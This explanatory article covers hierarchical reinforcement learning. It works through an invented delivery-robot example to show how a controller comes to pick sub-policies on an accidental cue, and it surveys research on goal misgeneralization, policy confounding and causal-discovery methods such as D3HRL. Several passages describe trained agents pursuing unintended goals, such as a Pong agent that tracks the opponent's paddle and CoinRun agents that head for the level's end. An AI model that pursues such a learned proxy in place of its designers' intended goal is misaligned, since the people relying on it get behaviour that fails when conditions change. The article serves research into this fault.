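# How a learned controller in hierarchical reinforcement learning comes to choose sub-policies its designer did not intend

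## How a controller learns to choose among lower-level behaviours

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that divides decisions between levels. The lower level holds behaviours that each last for some time, such as walking to a doorway or grasping an object, and the upper level learns which one to run next. Because the upper level receives reward for the overall result, it can earn that reward in training while choosing behaviours by criteria the designer did not intend. The difference may stay hidden until conditions change.

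### From one level to two

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a single level. At each time step the agent, the learning program, observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay.

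In a two-level arrangement, the *controller* is the learned upper policy that decides which sub-policy runs next. A *sub-policy* is a lower-level behaviour that the controller can start. The sub-policy then picks the primitive actions, each of which lasts a single step. Papers also call the controller a meta-policy, meta-controller, manager, master policy or high-level policy, and they call sub-policies options or skills.

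A controller that chooses among a few competent behaviours can learn faster than an agent that chooses every joint movement, because it has far fewer decisions to get right. However, a fixed set of sub-policies may rule out the best policy, which primitive actions can always express, as Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, their overview of the field. Their example is a door-opening skill that fails when the door sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle.

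### What an option consists of

The usual formal description of a sub-policy goes back to Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, who called it an option and gave it these parts:

- an *initiation set*, the states in which the option may start;
- an internal policy, which picks the primitive actions while the option runs;
- a stopping condition, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

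An option for opening a door might start only in states where there is a door, reach for the knob and turn it, and stop once the door is open. An option's *exit state* is the state the system is in when the option stops.

The initiation set and the stopping condition together determine the states in which the internal policy has to work. Sutton and colleagues describe a handwritten routine that docks a mobile robot with its battery charger. The programmer need only write it for states where the charger is in sight, because the option cannot start anywhere else and can stop as soon as the charger is out of view. According to Klissarov and colleagues, later researchers commonly assume that every option may start in every state. Then only the controller's own learning keeps the docking routine from starting in a room without a charger.

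### The controller's update

Sutton and colleagues showed that an MDP with a fixed set of options, each of which runs to its end, forms a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), a decision problem in which each choice takes a variable amount of time. The controller can therefore learn by slightly altered versions of ordinary methods. The simplest is SMDP Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, o), each of which is the return to expect from starting option o in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Every time an option ends, the controller revises one entry:

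Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here s is the state in which the option started, k is the number of steps it ran, and s′ is the state in which it ended. The discounted reward collected during the run is r = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ. The maximum is over the options o′ available in s′, so it is the controller's highest current value estimate for that state. The factor γᵏ discounts this value for the k steps the option took to reach s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate from this run and the old estimate, and the step size α sets the fraction of that difference that the update adds to the old estimate.

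Suppose a sub-policy walks for six steps, collects no reward on the way and stops in a state where the controller's highest value estimate is 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of α = 1/8, the update target is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and an estimate that was 0 rises to about 0.07. Over many repetitions it approaches 0.53. The estimate for a sub-policy that takes ten steps to reach the same state approaches 0.35, so the controller comes to prefer the quicker one.

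The update uses each run's reward, duration and exit state, but not the sub-policy's intended purpose or the reason it worked. Two sub-policies that earn the same reward in the same time and lead to equally good exit states therefore end up with equal estimates, even if the designer regards one as the right choice and the other as a fluke. The controller's *selection rule* is the mapping from situations to sub-policies that this process produces.

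In an early experiment by Sutton and colleagues with a true two-level system, reward led the controller to use sub-policies for something nobody had built them to do. The experiment used a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, in which a single-step move goes in an unintended direction one time in three. The experimenters supplied eight sub-policies, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. When the goal lay in a hallway, these sub-policies let the agent reach it much sooner than single-step moves did. The experimenters then put the goal in the middle of a room, where no sub-policy leads, and gave one controller only these sub-policies. The best it could do was keep moving between hallways and sometimes reach the goal through a stray step. In the long run it did worse than agents that also had single-step moves. The case was harmless, and the experimenters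 understood it fully.

A table of estimates works only when there are few states. Larger systems estimate Q with a neural network, or use policy-gradient methods, which skip Q and directly shift the controller's choice probabilities towards higher return. With a network, an update in one state also changes the choice in other states the network represents similarly, including states the agent has never visited.

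### When the controller gets to choose

The update above assumes that the controller waits for one sub-policy to end before it picks another. This scheme, known as call-and-return, is the most widely used. Its weakness is that the controller cannot switch if a sub-policy starts to go badly partway through. Sutton and colleagues proved that, when the sub-policies are fixed, interrupting one whenever switching has a higher value never lowers the return. This guarantee does not easily extend to sub-policies that are still being learned. Klissarov and colleagues warn that unrestricted interruption can then gradually eliminate the hierarchy, because the agent may learn to end every sub-policy after one step.

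Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, compared call-and-return, where the controller commits to a sub-policy until it ends, with choosing afresh at every step. They used a small grid world with a reward of −1 per step. The controller that is optimal for call-and-return scores −12 when run that way and −11 when it chooses afresh at every step. The controller that is optimal for choosing afresh scores −8 when run that way and −14 under call-and-return. These are exact calculations for one constructed example, so the sizes of the gaps mean little elsewhere. But the ordering illustrates that the quality of a selection rule depends on when the controller chooses, so an engineer who changes this after training can turn a good rule into a poor one without changing any parameters.

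### A list, a subgoal or a code

Controllers also differ in what they pass down. Some pick an entry from a fixed list. In *Meta Learning Shared Hierarchies* (Frans, Ho and colleagues, 2017), a "master policy" picks one of K numbered sub-policies every N steps. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had 1,000 steps to walk to a target and each choice lasted 200 steps, so the controller made five choices per episode, and a mistaken one committed the robot to the wrong behaviour for a fifth of the episode.

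Other controllers choose a subgoal, a state or region to reach, and pass it as an input to a sub-policy that selects the actions to reach it. Kulkarni and colleagues proposed a well-known version, the meta-controller framework, in 2016. Rafati and Noelle (2018) describe and extend it in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. In these papers, "meta-controller" refers to the upper level and "controller" to the lower level. The two levels learn from different rewards. In one of Rafati and Noelle's tasks, the environment gives a reward of 10 for reaching a key and 100 for reaching a car with the key, and the upper level learns to pick subgoals that maximise this external reward. The lower level receives an internal reward for reaching whatever subgoal it is given, whether or not that subgoal is useful. In the 2016 version, the designer had to list the candidate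 subgoals in advance. Rafati and Noelle added a method that finds candidates in the agent's recent experience, so the designer no longer has to list them.

A controller can also output a continuous code, a vector of numbers that one shared network turns into behaviour. In some of these systems, as Klissarov and colleagues explain, nearby codes produce similar behaviours, so the controller can interpolate between behaviours it has tried. The drawback is that people usually can't judge whether a vector of numbers makes sense in a given situation, as they can with a subgoal such as "the doorway". Sub-policies described in plain language, which controllers built on language models use, are easier to interpret.

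### Frozen and jointly trained sub-policies

A *frozen sub-policy* is one whose parameters stay fixed while the controller trains. Freezing gives the controller a stable set of choices. If both levels learn at once, a sub-policy's behaviour may change during training, making the controller's earlier estimates for it wrong.

Frans and colleagues dealt with this by alternating between two phases. In a warm-up phase, only the controller learns, while the sub-policies stay fixed. Both levels then learn together for a limited period, after which the controller starts again from scratch on a new task. They justify the warm-up with a navigation task that has two possible destinations and two sub-policies. If the controller chooses at random, the best that either sub-policy can do is head for the midpoint. The sub-policies benefit from specialising only when the controller already picks the correct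 destination. The experiment partly supported this argument. Without the warm-up, both sub-policies at first moved to the same destination, and one of them drifted towards the other destination only gradually.

Klissarov and colleagues describe another feedback loop, which arises when initiation sets are learned. If a sub-policy that is still improving fails from some state, its estimated chance of success there falls. The agent then starts it there less often, so the sub-policy gets less of the data it needs to improve. Without correction, the initiation sets shrink over the agent's lifetime.

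The training scheme strongly affects how easy it is to trace a fault. If the sub-policies are frozen, any change in the agent's own behaviour during the controller's training comes from the selection rule. With joint training, a bad outcome may come from the controller's choice, from a sub-policy that no longer does what its label suggests, or from a mixture of the two that is hard to separate.

### What the designer supplies

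In a typical system, the designer supplies the reward, the training environments, the controller's inputs and often the sub-policies or subgoals. Some frameworks let the designer fix more. In Hierarchies of Abstract Machines, from the 1990s, the designer writes a partial program, and the agent learns to make the choices the program leaves open. For example, the agent might learn which object to pick up, while the program requires it to then carry that object to a door. In MAXQ, from the same period, the designer specifies the whole hierarchy of subtasks, and the agent learns values and policies within it.

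Even so, some choices remain open, and reward determines them. The *intended selection rule* is the mapping the designer wanted, including the reason for choosing each sub-policy. The update does not contain this rule, so the rule can influence training only through what the designer supplies, which constrains the learned rule only where there are data. *Coverage* is the proportion of relevant states, and of relevant pairs of state and sub-policy, that the training or test data contain.

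### Names for what can go wrong

An *unintended correlation* is a relationship between a feature and success that holds in training but may fail later, and that the designer did not mean the controller to rely on. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, although the training reward was correct. *Reward misspecification* occurs when the reward itself omits or misstates part of what the designer wants.

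A thought experiment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) helps to distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification, though it concerns a single policy. An agent is trained in mazes where every door is red, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Reaching doors and reaching red things therefore bring the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for either. If it goes skilfully to the red objects, that is goal misgeneralization, because the reward was right but the agent learned to pursue the colour. If the designer had mistakenly rewarded touching red things, the same behaviour would be reward misspecification.

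Goal misgeneralization requires some competence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes it from capability misgeneralization, in which a policy acts incompetently in unfamiliar conditions. Definitions differ on how much competence is required. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) requires only that the agent keep its capabilities and pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also requires that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Under this stricter definition, a controller whose sub-policies cannot achieve the intended goal in the new setting does not qualify, even if it chooses sub-policies its designer did not intend.

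These works define the term for a policy or model as a whole. The definitions extend fairly easily to a hierarchy because, as Sutton and colleagues point out, a controller and its sub-policies together determine an ordinary policy over primitive actions. Experimental findings about a single policy, however, may not hold for controllers.

An outer controller is called "outer" because of its place in the hierarchy. Outer alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues use the phrase, is instead the problem of closing the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intentions, which arises as much in systems with one level as in systems with two. A controller also does not have to be a mesa-optimizer, their word for a learned model that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective it represents internally. A network that maps each state directly to a sub-policy does no such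 search, even if its choices look purposeful.

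## How an accidental regularity becomes the rule for choosing

The controller's update does not depend on why a sub-policy worked, so it can raise the sub-policy's estimated value in states with any feature that happened to coincide with success during training. The controller then picks the sub-policy more often in those states, and further successes there raise the estimate again. An unintended correlation can thus become the selection rule even when the reward is correct and every sub-policy works.

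### A lamp and a loading bay

In an invented example, a delivery robot has two frozen sub-policies. WAIT holds the robot until a safe route is free and brings a return of 4. CUT drives through a loading bay and brings a return of 8 if the bay is empty and −12 if it is occupied. The designer wants the controller to choose CUT only when the camera shows an empty bay. But the controller also receives the colour of a wall lamp, which is green in half of all decisions and red in the rest. In training, the bay is empty in 98% of the green cases and none of the red cases.

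Suppose at first that the controller keeps one row of estimates for green and one for red, and that each delivery involves a single decision. All estimates start at 0 and the step size is 1/8. The first CUT through an empty bay on green raises its estimate to 1, and the second raises it to about 1.9, while a first WAIT raises its estimate only to 0.5. Over many deliveries, the estimate for CUT on green settles around 0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 12 = 7.6, compared with 4 for WAIT. On red, the estimate for CUT falls towards −12. The controller therefore cuts on green and waits on red.

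An occasional collision does little to change this. If the estimate is 7.6, one return of −12 lowers it to 5.15. That is still above 4, so the controller keeps choosing CUT on green, and the next few empty bays raise the estimate again. The estimate falls below 4 only after two occupied bays in close succession.

The lamp rule earns an average of 0.5 × 7.6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.8 per decision. The camera rule cuts in the 49% of decisions in which the bay is empty and waits in the rest, so it earns 0.49 × 8 + 0.51 × 4 = 5.96. Always waiting would earn 4. The lamp rule therefore achieves about 92% of the camera rule's improvement over always waiting, so a learner that has found the lamp rule has little left to gain.

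### Why the return barely separates the two rules

In training, the two rules make different choices only when the lamp is green and the bay is occupied, which happens in 1% of decisions. In each such case, the lamp rule earns 16 less than the other rule. A batch of 100 decisions has a 37% chance of containing no such case, and then both rules earn the same. An engineer who ran each rule separately would need about 1,700 decisions per rule before the expected gap of 0.16 per decision reached twice its standard error (a measure of chance variation in the comparison). If the bay had been empty in every green case, no number of training decisions would have distinguished the rules.

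The camera rule and the lamp rule also differ when the lamp is red and the bay is empty. The controller would then cut under the camera rule and wait under the lamp rule. This combination never occurs in training, so no training return depends on what the controller would do in it.

A controller that receives both the lamp colour and the camera image will not necessarily learn the lamp rule. A tabular controller, with a separate row for every combination, would eventually learn to wait when the lamp is green and the bay is occupied. A neural network, however, shares its parameters between states, and 49 of every 50 green cases favour CUT. Whether it learns to treat the remaining case differently depends on how long it trains and how easily it can extract each feature. Lamp colour may be much easier to extract than whether a cluttered bay is occupied.

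The lamp rule does worse than the camera rule when the correlation weakens. Let p be the share of green cases in which the bay is empty, and suppose the bay is still never empty on red. CUT on green is then worth 20p − 12. The lamp rule averages 10p − 4 and the camera rule 2p + 4.

| Bay empty when the lamp is green | CUT on green | Lamp rule | Camera rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 6 | 6 |
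| 98% (training) | 7.6 | 5.8 | 5.96 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 0 | 2 | 5.2 |

When the lamp and the bay agree less than 80% of the time, the robot would get more reward by always waiting than by choosing CUT on green. At 60%, the lamp rule yields less than half the reward of the camera rule. CUT still drives through the bay as designed, and the reward still accounts for collisions by subtracting 12 when the bay is occupied. The selection rule is also the same as in training, and the only difference is that the lamp and the bay agree less often.

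### A shortcut in Pong

The video game Pong provides a real counterpart, although with a single policy and no controller. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so their heights nearly always match. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2024 paper, reports a Pearson correlation of 99.6% between the two positions, recorded every 10 frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames.

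*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that relies on this regularity. The agent was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and reaches the maximum score in the ordinary game. It learned to estimate the ball's height from the height of the opponent's paddle, so when the paddle is invisible, it moves down at the wrong moment and misses the ball. Its performance also drops if the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent.

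The maximum score did not reveal this, and neither did a map of the screen areas that most influenced the agent's decision, a common kind of explanation. The map led outside reviewers to believe that the agent understood the game. It highlighted the opponent's paddle, which a good player might also watch in order to aim past it.

The same problem appears beyond Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on. Scores fell sharply across several algorithms and network designs, while people had no such trouble. In the platform game CoinRun, agents learned to head for the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training. A controller that receives similar inputs and learns from the same kind of return could pick up shortcuts too.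 This is an inference, and these experiments don't show how often it would happen.

### Common causes and filtered data

The way an unintended correlation arises determines what will break it. In their survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) distinguish between correlations that come from a common cause and those that come from selecting cases by a common effect.

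A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables. In the robot's warehouse, it could be the lorry schedule. When no lorry is due, the control system turns the lamp green, and the bay is usually empty. The lamp doesn't affect the bay, but each helps predict the other as long as lorries keep to the schedule. Once the warehouse accepts unscheduled lorries, the lamp still follows the schedule, so it can be green when the bay is occupied.

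Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, tested how much an agent's performance falls when an accidental regularity in its training no longer holds. In one of their driving tasks, traffic is heavy by day and light by night during training, because human activity, which the agent cannot observe, follows the time of day. The test breaks this link. Across eight driving and robot-arm tasks, soft actor-critic, a standard single-policy algorithm, scored between 0.08 and 0.81 after such a change, on a scale where its score in training conditions was 1.00. Methods that train an agent to withstand random noise did not reliably help, and on some tasks they did worse. Noise around familiar states rarely produces a combination such as heavy traffic at night.

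Four of the eight tasks linked a relevant feature to an irrelevant one, as the lamp example does. The other four linked two relevant features, such as the positions of a door and its handle. Ding and colleagues call this second kind of link a composition correlation and name hierarchical reinforcement learning as a typical setting for it, although their tests used no controller. A penalty that pushed the policy to use fewer inputs made it more robust to irrelevant features but did not help with composition correlations. A controller likewise cannot solve the problem by ignoring a feature that it needs for some of its choices.

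Breaking up the correlations in the data did help. The experimenters replaced one feature of a recorded state with the value from another state that was similar except for a large difference in that feature. A learned model then predicted what would follow from the altered state. With this method, scores after the change ranged from 0.61 to 1.04. But the swaps can also destroy real causal links, and performance fell in both the original and the changed conditions when the method altered more than about 80% of the data. Ding and colleagues tested the method only on states described by a small number of variables, not on images.

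A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. Even if the variables are independent overall, they can become correlated among cases selected for that effect. Deng and colleagues give the example of a click on a recommended item, which may result from the user's taste or the item's popularity. Among clicked items, low popularity suggests that the user's taste led to the click, even if taste and popularity are unrelated in general.

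Suppose the robot's engineers build its training scenarios from past trips that arrived on time. A trip arrives on time if the load is light or the bay is empty, and each condition holds independently in half of all trips. The bay was therefore empty on every on-time trip with a heavy load, but on only half of those with a light load. As a result, CUT with a heavy load always returns 8 in training. In ordinary operation, the load is unrelated to whether the bay is empty, and the same choice averages −2.

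Under call-and-return, the controller in a two-level system makes decisions only in states where a sub-policy has just stopped. If the stopping condition depends on two features, those features may correlate at the controller's decision points and nowhere else. This possibility follows from the structure of the system, but none of the experiments described here measured it.

### Why acting on the world is not enough

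Reinforcement learning agents can make these errors even though they act and observe the results. This includes agents trained with on-policy methods, which learn only from data that the current policy collects. Deng and colleagues explain that acting reveals the effect of an action, but not which features of the situation were responsible for the result. In their example, a recommendation system is trained on data where the items that users click always contain certain clickbait phrases. The system can learn to recommend items by those phrases, even though it chose every recommendation itself.

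The robot's estimate of 7.6 is correct for CUT when the lamp is green in the training environment. In the notation of causal inference, the controller has estimated the return given a green lamp and do(CUT), where "do" marks something set from outside rather than observed. The controller chooses CUT but only observes the lamp. If someone switched the lamp to green at random moments, the bay would be empty 49% of the time, as it is overall, and CUT on green would average 0.49 × 8 − 0.51 × 12 = −2.2. An engineer can expose the lamp rule by changing the lamp independently of the bay, but this does not happen in the controller's ordinary training.

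The agent's behaviour can even create the correlation. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and demonstrate it in a small maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It must then travel to the far end and enter the goal of the same colour. The reward is 1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. The agent can remember the signal, but once trained, it takes the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other. Its position then indicates the colour, so it no longer needs the memory.

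Suau and colleagues trained agents in a maze with PPO, an on-policy method, and then put a patch of ice in the middle that pushed agents from one path to the other. The average return over ten trials dropped because the agents could no longer choose the correct goal, even though they had received the right signal and could have remembered it. The altered routes were also possible in the original maze, but the trained agents had stopped taking them.

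When the agent acts at random, predicting the reward requires both its position and the original signal. Under the optimal policy, the position alone is enough, because the agent takes the upper path only after one signal and the lower path only after the other. Suau and colleagues prove that predicting rewards and transitions along a given policy's routes never requires more information than predicting them in general, and sometimes requires less. A neural network that learns to discard seemingly unnecessary information can therefore discard something it will need as soon as the agent leaves its usual route.

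*Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, contrasts policy confounding with earlier work on imitation learning, where an agent learns from someone else's recorded behaviour and plays no part in forming the correlations. A controller could plausibly suffer from policy confounding too. If it starts one sub-policy after a green signal and another after a purple one, the two may leave the robot in different exit states. Because the exit state then indicates which signal appeared, the controller can base its next choice on the exit state alone. If a sub-policy later stopped somewhere unusual, the controller would make the wrong choice. This extrapolates from the work of Suau and colleagues, who studied single policies.

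### Learning which subgoal leads to which

Some researchers have tried to build hierarchies from causes instead of correlations. Their methods infer from data which variables influence others, a process called causal discovery, and record the result as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

Passive observation can mislead these methods just as it misleads an agent. Dillies and colleagues built a tool that derives a game's rules from the game's internal memory. In Pong, the tool derived the rule that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed. The paddle actually moves towards the ball, but the simpler equation fitted almost all of the data. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed directly and checking whether the paddle's movement changes with it. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) had already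 automated a version of this idea. Its method learns a causal model from the agent's experience, then rewards the agent for actions likely to reveal false links in the model.

In a hierarchy, an agent can intervene by using the sub-policies it already has. *Causality-driven Hierarchical Structure Discovery for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents CDHRL, a method that does this. It starts with the primitive actions and looks for variables that they influence. It trains sub-policies to control those variables, then uses them to look for more variables. When it finds nothing more to add, it trains an upper policy to choose among the sub-policies. The causal graph therefore shapes which sub-policies are available, but the upper policy still chooses among them to maximize external reward.

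False links in the graph can make the hierarchy worse. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a craftsman who needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe. Gathering stone alone will probably reveal nothing about pickaxes. Once the agent can obtain both at will, it can discover that together they make a pickaxe possible. The paper's method chooses the next subgoal to explore by its estimated effect on the final goal, or by the shortest route to that goal.

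Khorasani and colleagues compared their discovery algorithm with the older one behind CDHRL in a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. The older algorithm's graphs contained 15.6 false links on average and missed 4.2 real ones, while the new algorithm's graphs contained 6.3 false links and missed 6.0 real ones. The new graphs were better overall, and agents that used them learned faster. But they missed more real links, and a missing link can leave a sub-policy without a subgoal it needs, whereas a false link adds an unnecessary one. Khorasani and colleagues also show that some real links cannot be recovered from the data their method collects.

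These methods also need a suitable list of variables. *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for requiring strong prior knowledge of this kind and proposes finding subgoals by measuring how much the agent's behaviour influences its environment.

### D3HRL and its test for false links

D3HRL (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the method most directly concerned with unintended correlations in a hierarchy, and it builds on the code of CDHRL. The paper's motivating example is a fire, which brings both fire engines and casualties. An agent that learned from the correlation alone might conclude that sending fire engines causes casualties, and stop sending them.

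D3HRL also accounts for actions that may take several steps to have an effect. The designer sets a maximum delay, and parallel processes each search for causal links at one delay, such as one step or four. Whenever a variable changes, the method collects the steps that led up to the change, along with comparison data from periods without the intervention under study. Neural networks then learn to predict each variable from different sets of possible causes. A link becomes a candidate if its learned probability of existing is at least 0.8.

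Each candidate then goes through a conditional independence test. The test measures how much a possible cause C adds to the prediction of an effect E once the other relevant causes, Z, are known:

I(C; E | Z) = H(E | Z) − H(E | Z, C)

H stands for uncertainty, so the formula measures how much learning C reduces uncertainty about E. Z contains the other known causes of E and the known causes of C. In one task, for example, the same kind of action yields both wood and stone after three steps. Because the amount of wood also tends to persist, the amount four steps ago can appear to cause the present amount of stone. Once Z includes the action, the amount of wood gives no further information about the stone. D3HRL keeps a link only if the value exceeds 0.05, a threshold that Zhao and colleagues had chosen in a separate experiment. If a link passes at several time spans, the method keeps the shortest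 span.

The surviving links define the hierarchy. If stone and sticks are causes of a stone pickaxe, the network that learns to make the pickaxe can call the sub-policies for stone and sticks, as well as primitive actions. The process then repeats with the new sub-policy available. D3HRL retests rejected links in later rounds, because there may be too little early data to reveal a real cause. Once a sub-policy has trained successfully, D3HRL no longer retests the corresponding accepted links, so any false ones remain.

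Zhao and colleagues ran two tasks in two-dimensional Minecraft and two in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, and modified them to include delays. All four tasks reward the agent only on completion. In the GetIron task, the agent must gather wood and stone, craft sticks and a stone tool, collect iron ore and coal, and smelt the iron. The researchers varied the delays and the supply of resources, and averaged all results over five random seeds.

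They compared D3HRL with CDHRL and with three methods that do no causal discovery: HAC, Option-Critic and LESSON. These three received a prepared sequence of subgoals to help them. D3HRL had the best final success rates. CDHRL was ahead at first because links to indirect causes let it explore deeper into the task, but these surplus links later made its sub-policies harder to train. HAC reached no more than 3.8 layers into the causal chain. Option-Critic succeeded on the shallow MiniGrid tasks but not on Minecraft, and LESSON failed on every task.

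The clearest numerical results are for the learned graphs. These results use structural Hamming distance, which counts the links that differ between the learned graph and the true one, so lower is better.

| Task and maximum delay | CDHRL | D3HRL |
|---|---|---|
| GetIron, 1 step | 21.4 | 3.4 |
| GetIron, 4 steps | 24 | 2 |
| Wood2Wet, 4 steps | 1 | 0.4 |

In Wood2Wet, a MiniGrid task, D3HRL's distance stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 as the maximum delay rose from 1 step to 16, and the final success rates were similar.

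It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from the independence test, because Zhao and colleagues report no run with the test switched off. Their closest experiment to an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a method, compared two ways of collecting data. Working backwards from a change identified most links faster than working forwards from an action. The one-step version of GetIron offers some indirect evidence that the test helps. It has no long delays, and D3HRL's graph was still far more accurate than CDHRL's, though the better data collection may also have contributed.

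The test results are encouraging, but they cover only two spurious correlations. In GetIron with delays, most direct causes scored well above the threshold of 0.05 at their true time span. Zhao and colleagues also plotted 14 links that the method should reject. Twelve were indirect causes, most of which scored far below the threshold. The other two were spurious correlations like the one in the fire-engine example, and both scored 0.

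D3HRL offers good evidence that a hierarchy can avoid many false links between subgoals in small worlds with clearly separated variables. Its experiments measured task success, progress towards completion and the accuracy of the graph. They did not compare the controller's choices with an intended selection rule, so they do not show whether it chooses sub-policies for the intended reasons. Zhao and colleagues add that the method struggles when delays vary at random.

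D3HRL assumes that the data include every relevant cause. In the lamp example, if the lorry schedule drives both the lamp and the bay but is missing from the data, the independence test cannot account for it, and a false link between the lamp and the bay may survive. Even a perfect graph, with no arrow from the lamp to the bay, would only determine which sub-policies the controller can call. The lamp would still be among the controller's inputs, and calling CUT on green would still return 7.6 in training.

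## Why gaps in the states seen make the fault likely

The lamp rule survives in the robot's controller because training so rarely contradicts it. Two selection rules can earn different returns only if they choose different sub-policies somewhere. In a task with a single decision, the gap between the average returns of rules A and B is

J(A) − J(B) = Σ d(s) [ Q(s, A(s)) − Q(s, B(s)) ]

The sum runs over all states s, where d(s) is the share of decisions made in state s, A(s) and B(s) are the sub-policies the two rules choose there, and Q is the expected return from each choice. The bracket is zero wherever the rules agree. In longer tasks too, two rules that agree in every state the system reaches produce the same runs and therefore the same return. A *telling state* is one in which the two rules choose differently.

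### Missing one case in a hundred

Training produces only one state that distinguishes the lamp rule from the camera rule, a green lamp with an occupied bay, and it makes up 1% of decisions. The chance that none of n independent decisions occurs in this state is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.37 for 100 decisions, 0.05 for 300 and 0.01 for 459. Real decisions are seldom independent, though. If conditions at the bay last for ten decisions at a time, 300 decisions amount to 30 independent ones, and the chance of missing the state rises to 0.74.

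The other case in which the rules disagree, a red lamp with an empty bay, would never occur in the same warehouse, even over ten million decisions. To learn anything about it, the engineer has to change the warehouse, the simulator or how scenarios are sampled.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point for agents without a hierarchy. The lemma concerns an intended and an unintended objective that have the same optimal policies in every training situation. In at least one other situation, every policy that is optimal for the unintended objective does very badly on the intended one. An agent that competently pursues the unintended objective everywhere is also optimal for the intended objective in training, so a training process that may return any capable agent with optimal training behaviour may return this one. The lemma shows only that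 the fault is possible. How often it happens depends on which of the capable agents with optimal training behaviour a real training process tends to find.

Theorists often rule out the unseen case by assumption. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) studies a task close to a controller's: choosing among learned policies when the environment's dynamics have changed, such as picking the policy that leads through the nearest open door. Its analysis of when such choices are optimal assumes coverage, meaning that any initial state-action pair that can occur in the test can also occur in the training data. Red with an empty bay violates this kind of assumption, while green with an occupied bay satisfies it because 1% is more than zero. Even so, a controller can train on hundreds of decisions without encountering the green case. A designer therefore needs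 to know how often the state that would reveal the fault occurs, as well as whether it can occur.

### Forty thousand choices from a million steps

A controller tends to see fewer states than a single policy trained for the same time, because it makes choices less often. If each sub-policy runs for 25 steps, a million steps of training give the controller 40,000 choices. The controller of Frans and colleagues' four-legged robot chose every 200 steps, so it would make only 5,000. A telling state that occurs on average once in 10,000 choices would appear about four times in 40,000, with a 2% chance of never appearing.

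A single policy that acts at every step makes a million decisions in the same time, 25 times as many as the controller, but consecutive steps are similar, so its advantage in useful data is smaller than that. A controller may also need less data if it only has to distinguish a handful of situations. The shortage is worst when the controller receives the same rich inputs as its sub-policies, such as full camera images, but has only a small fraction of their decisions to learn from.

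The controller also needs data on pairs of states and sub-policies. To compare WAIT with CUT in the telling state, it has to try both there. Suppose it follows the lamp rule but, to keep exploring, chooses at random in 10% of decisions. It then picks WAIT in 5% of the telling cases, which is 0.05% of all decisions, or 20 of the 40,000.

Without exploration, the controller gets no new data on a sub-policy it has stopped choosing in some state, so a wrong estimate can last indefinitely. For example, the tabular controller that sees only the lamp starts with all estimates at 0 and uses a step size of 1/8. If its first CUT on green meets an occupied bay, the estimate for CUT falls to −1.5. The first WAIT raises the estimate for WAIT to 0.5, and a controller that always picks the higher estimate will wait on green from then on. The estimate for CUT stays at −1.5, even though CUT would have brought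 more reward on average in those conditions. With the 10% of random choices, the controller tries CUT in about one green decision out of 20. It needs seven clear runs to lift the estimate for CUT above that of WAIT, which takes about 140 green decisions.

Two techniques get more out of each run. Sutton and colleagues proposed intra-option learning, which updates several sub-policies from the same experience. After each primitive action, the learner revises the estimate of every sub-policy that would have picked that action in that state, whether or not it was the one running. The target for sub-policy o is

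r + γ [ (1 − β) Q(s′, o) + β max Q(s′, o′) ]

where r is the reward for that single step, s′ is the next state and β is the probability that o would stop there. If it continues, its own estimate applies, and if it stops, the controller's best next choice does. Two sub-policies that go down the same corridor to different rooms can therefore share the data from the corridor. WAIT and CUT have nothing to share, because one stands still while the other drives.

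The second technique, relabelling, suits controllers that pass subgoals to their sub-policies. Suppose the controller set the doorway as the subgoal and the robot ended up at the window. The learner can store that run as though the subgoal had been the window, which turns a failure into a valid example of reaching the window. If the sub-policies are still changing, relabelling can also update old records to match what the sub-policies now do.

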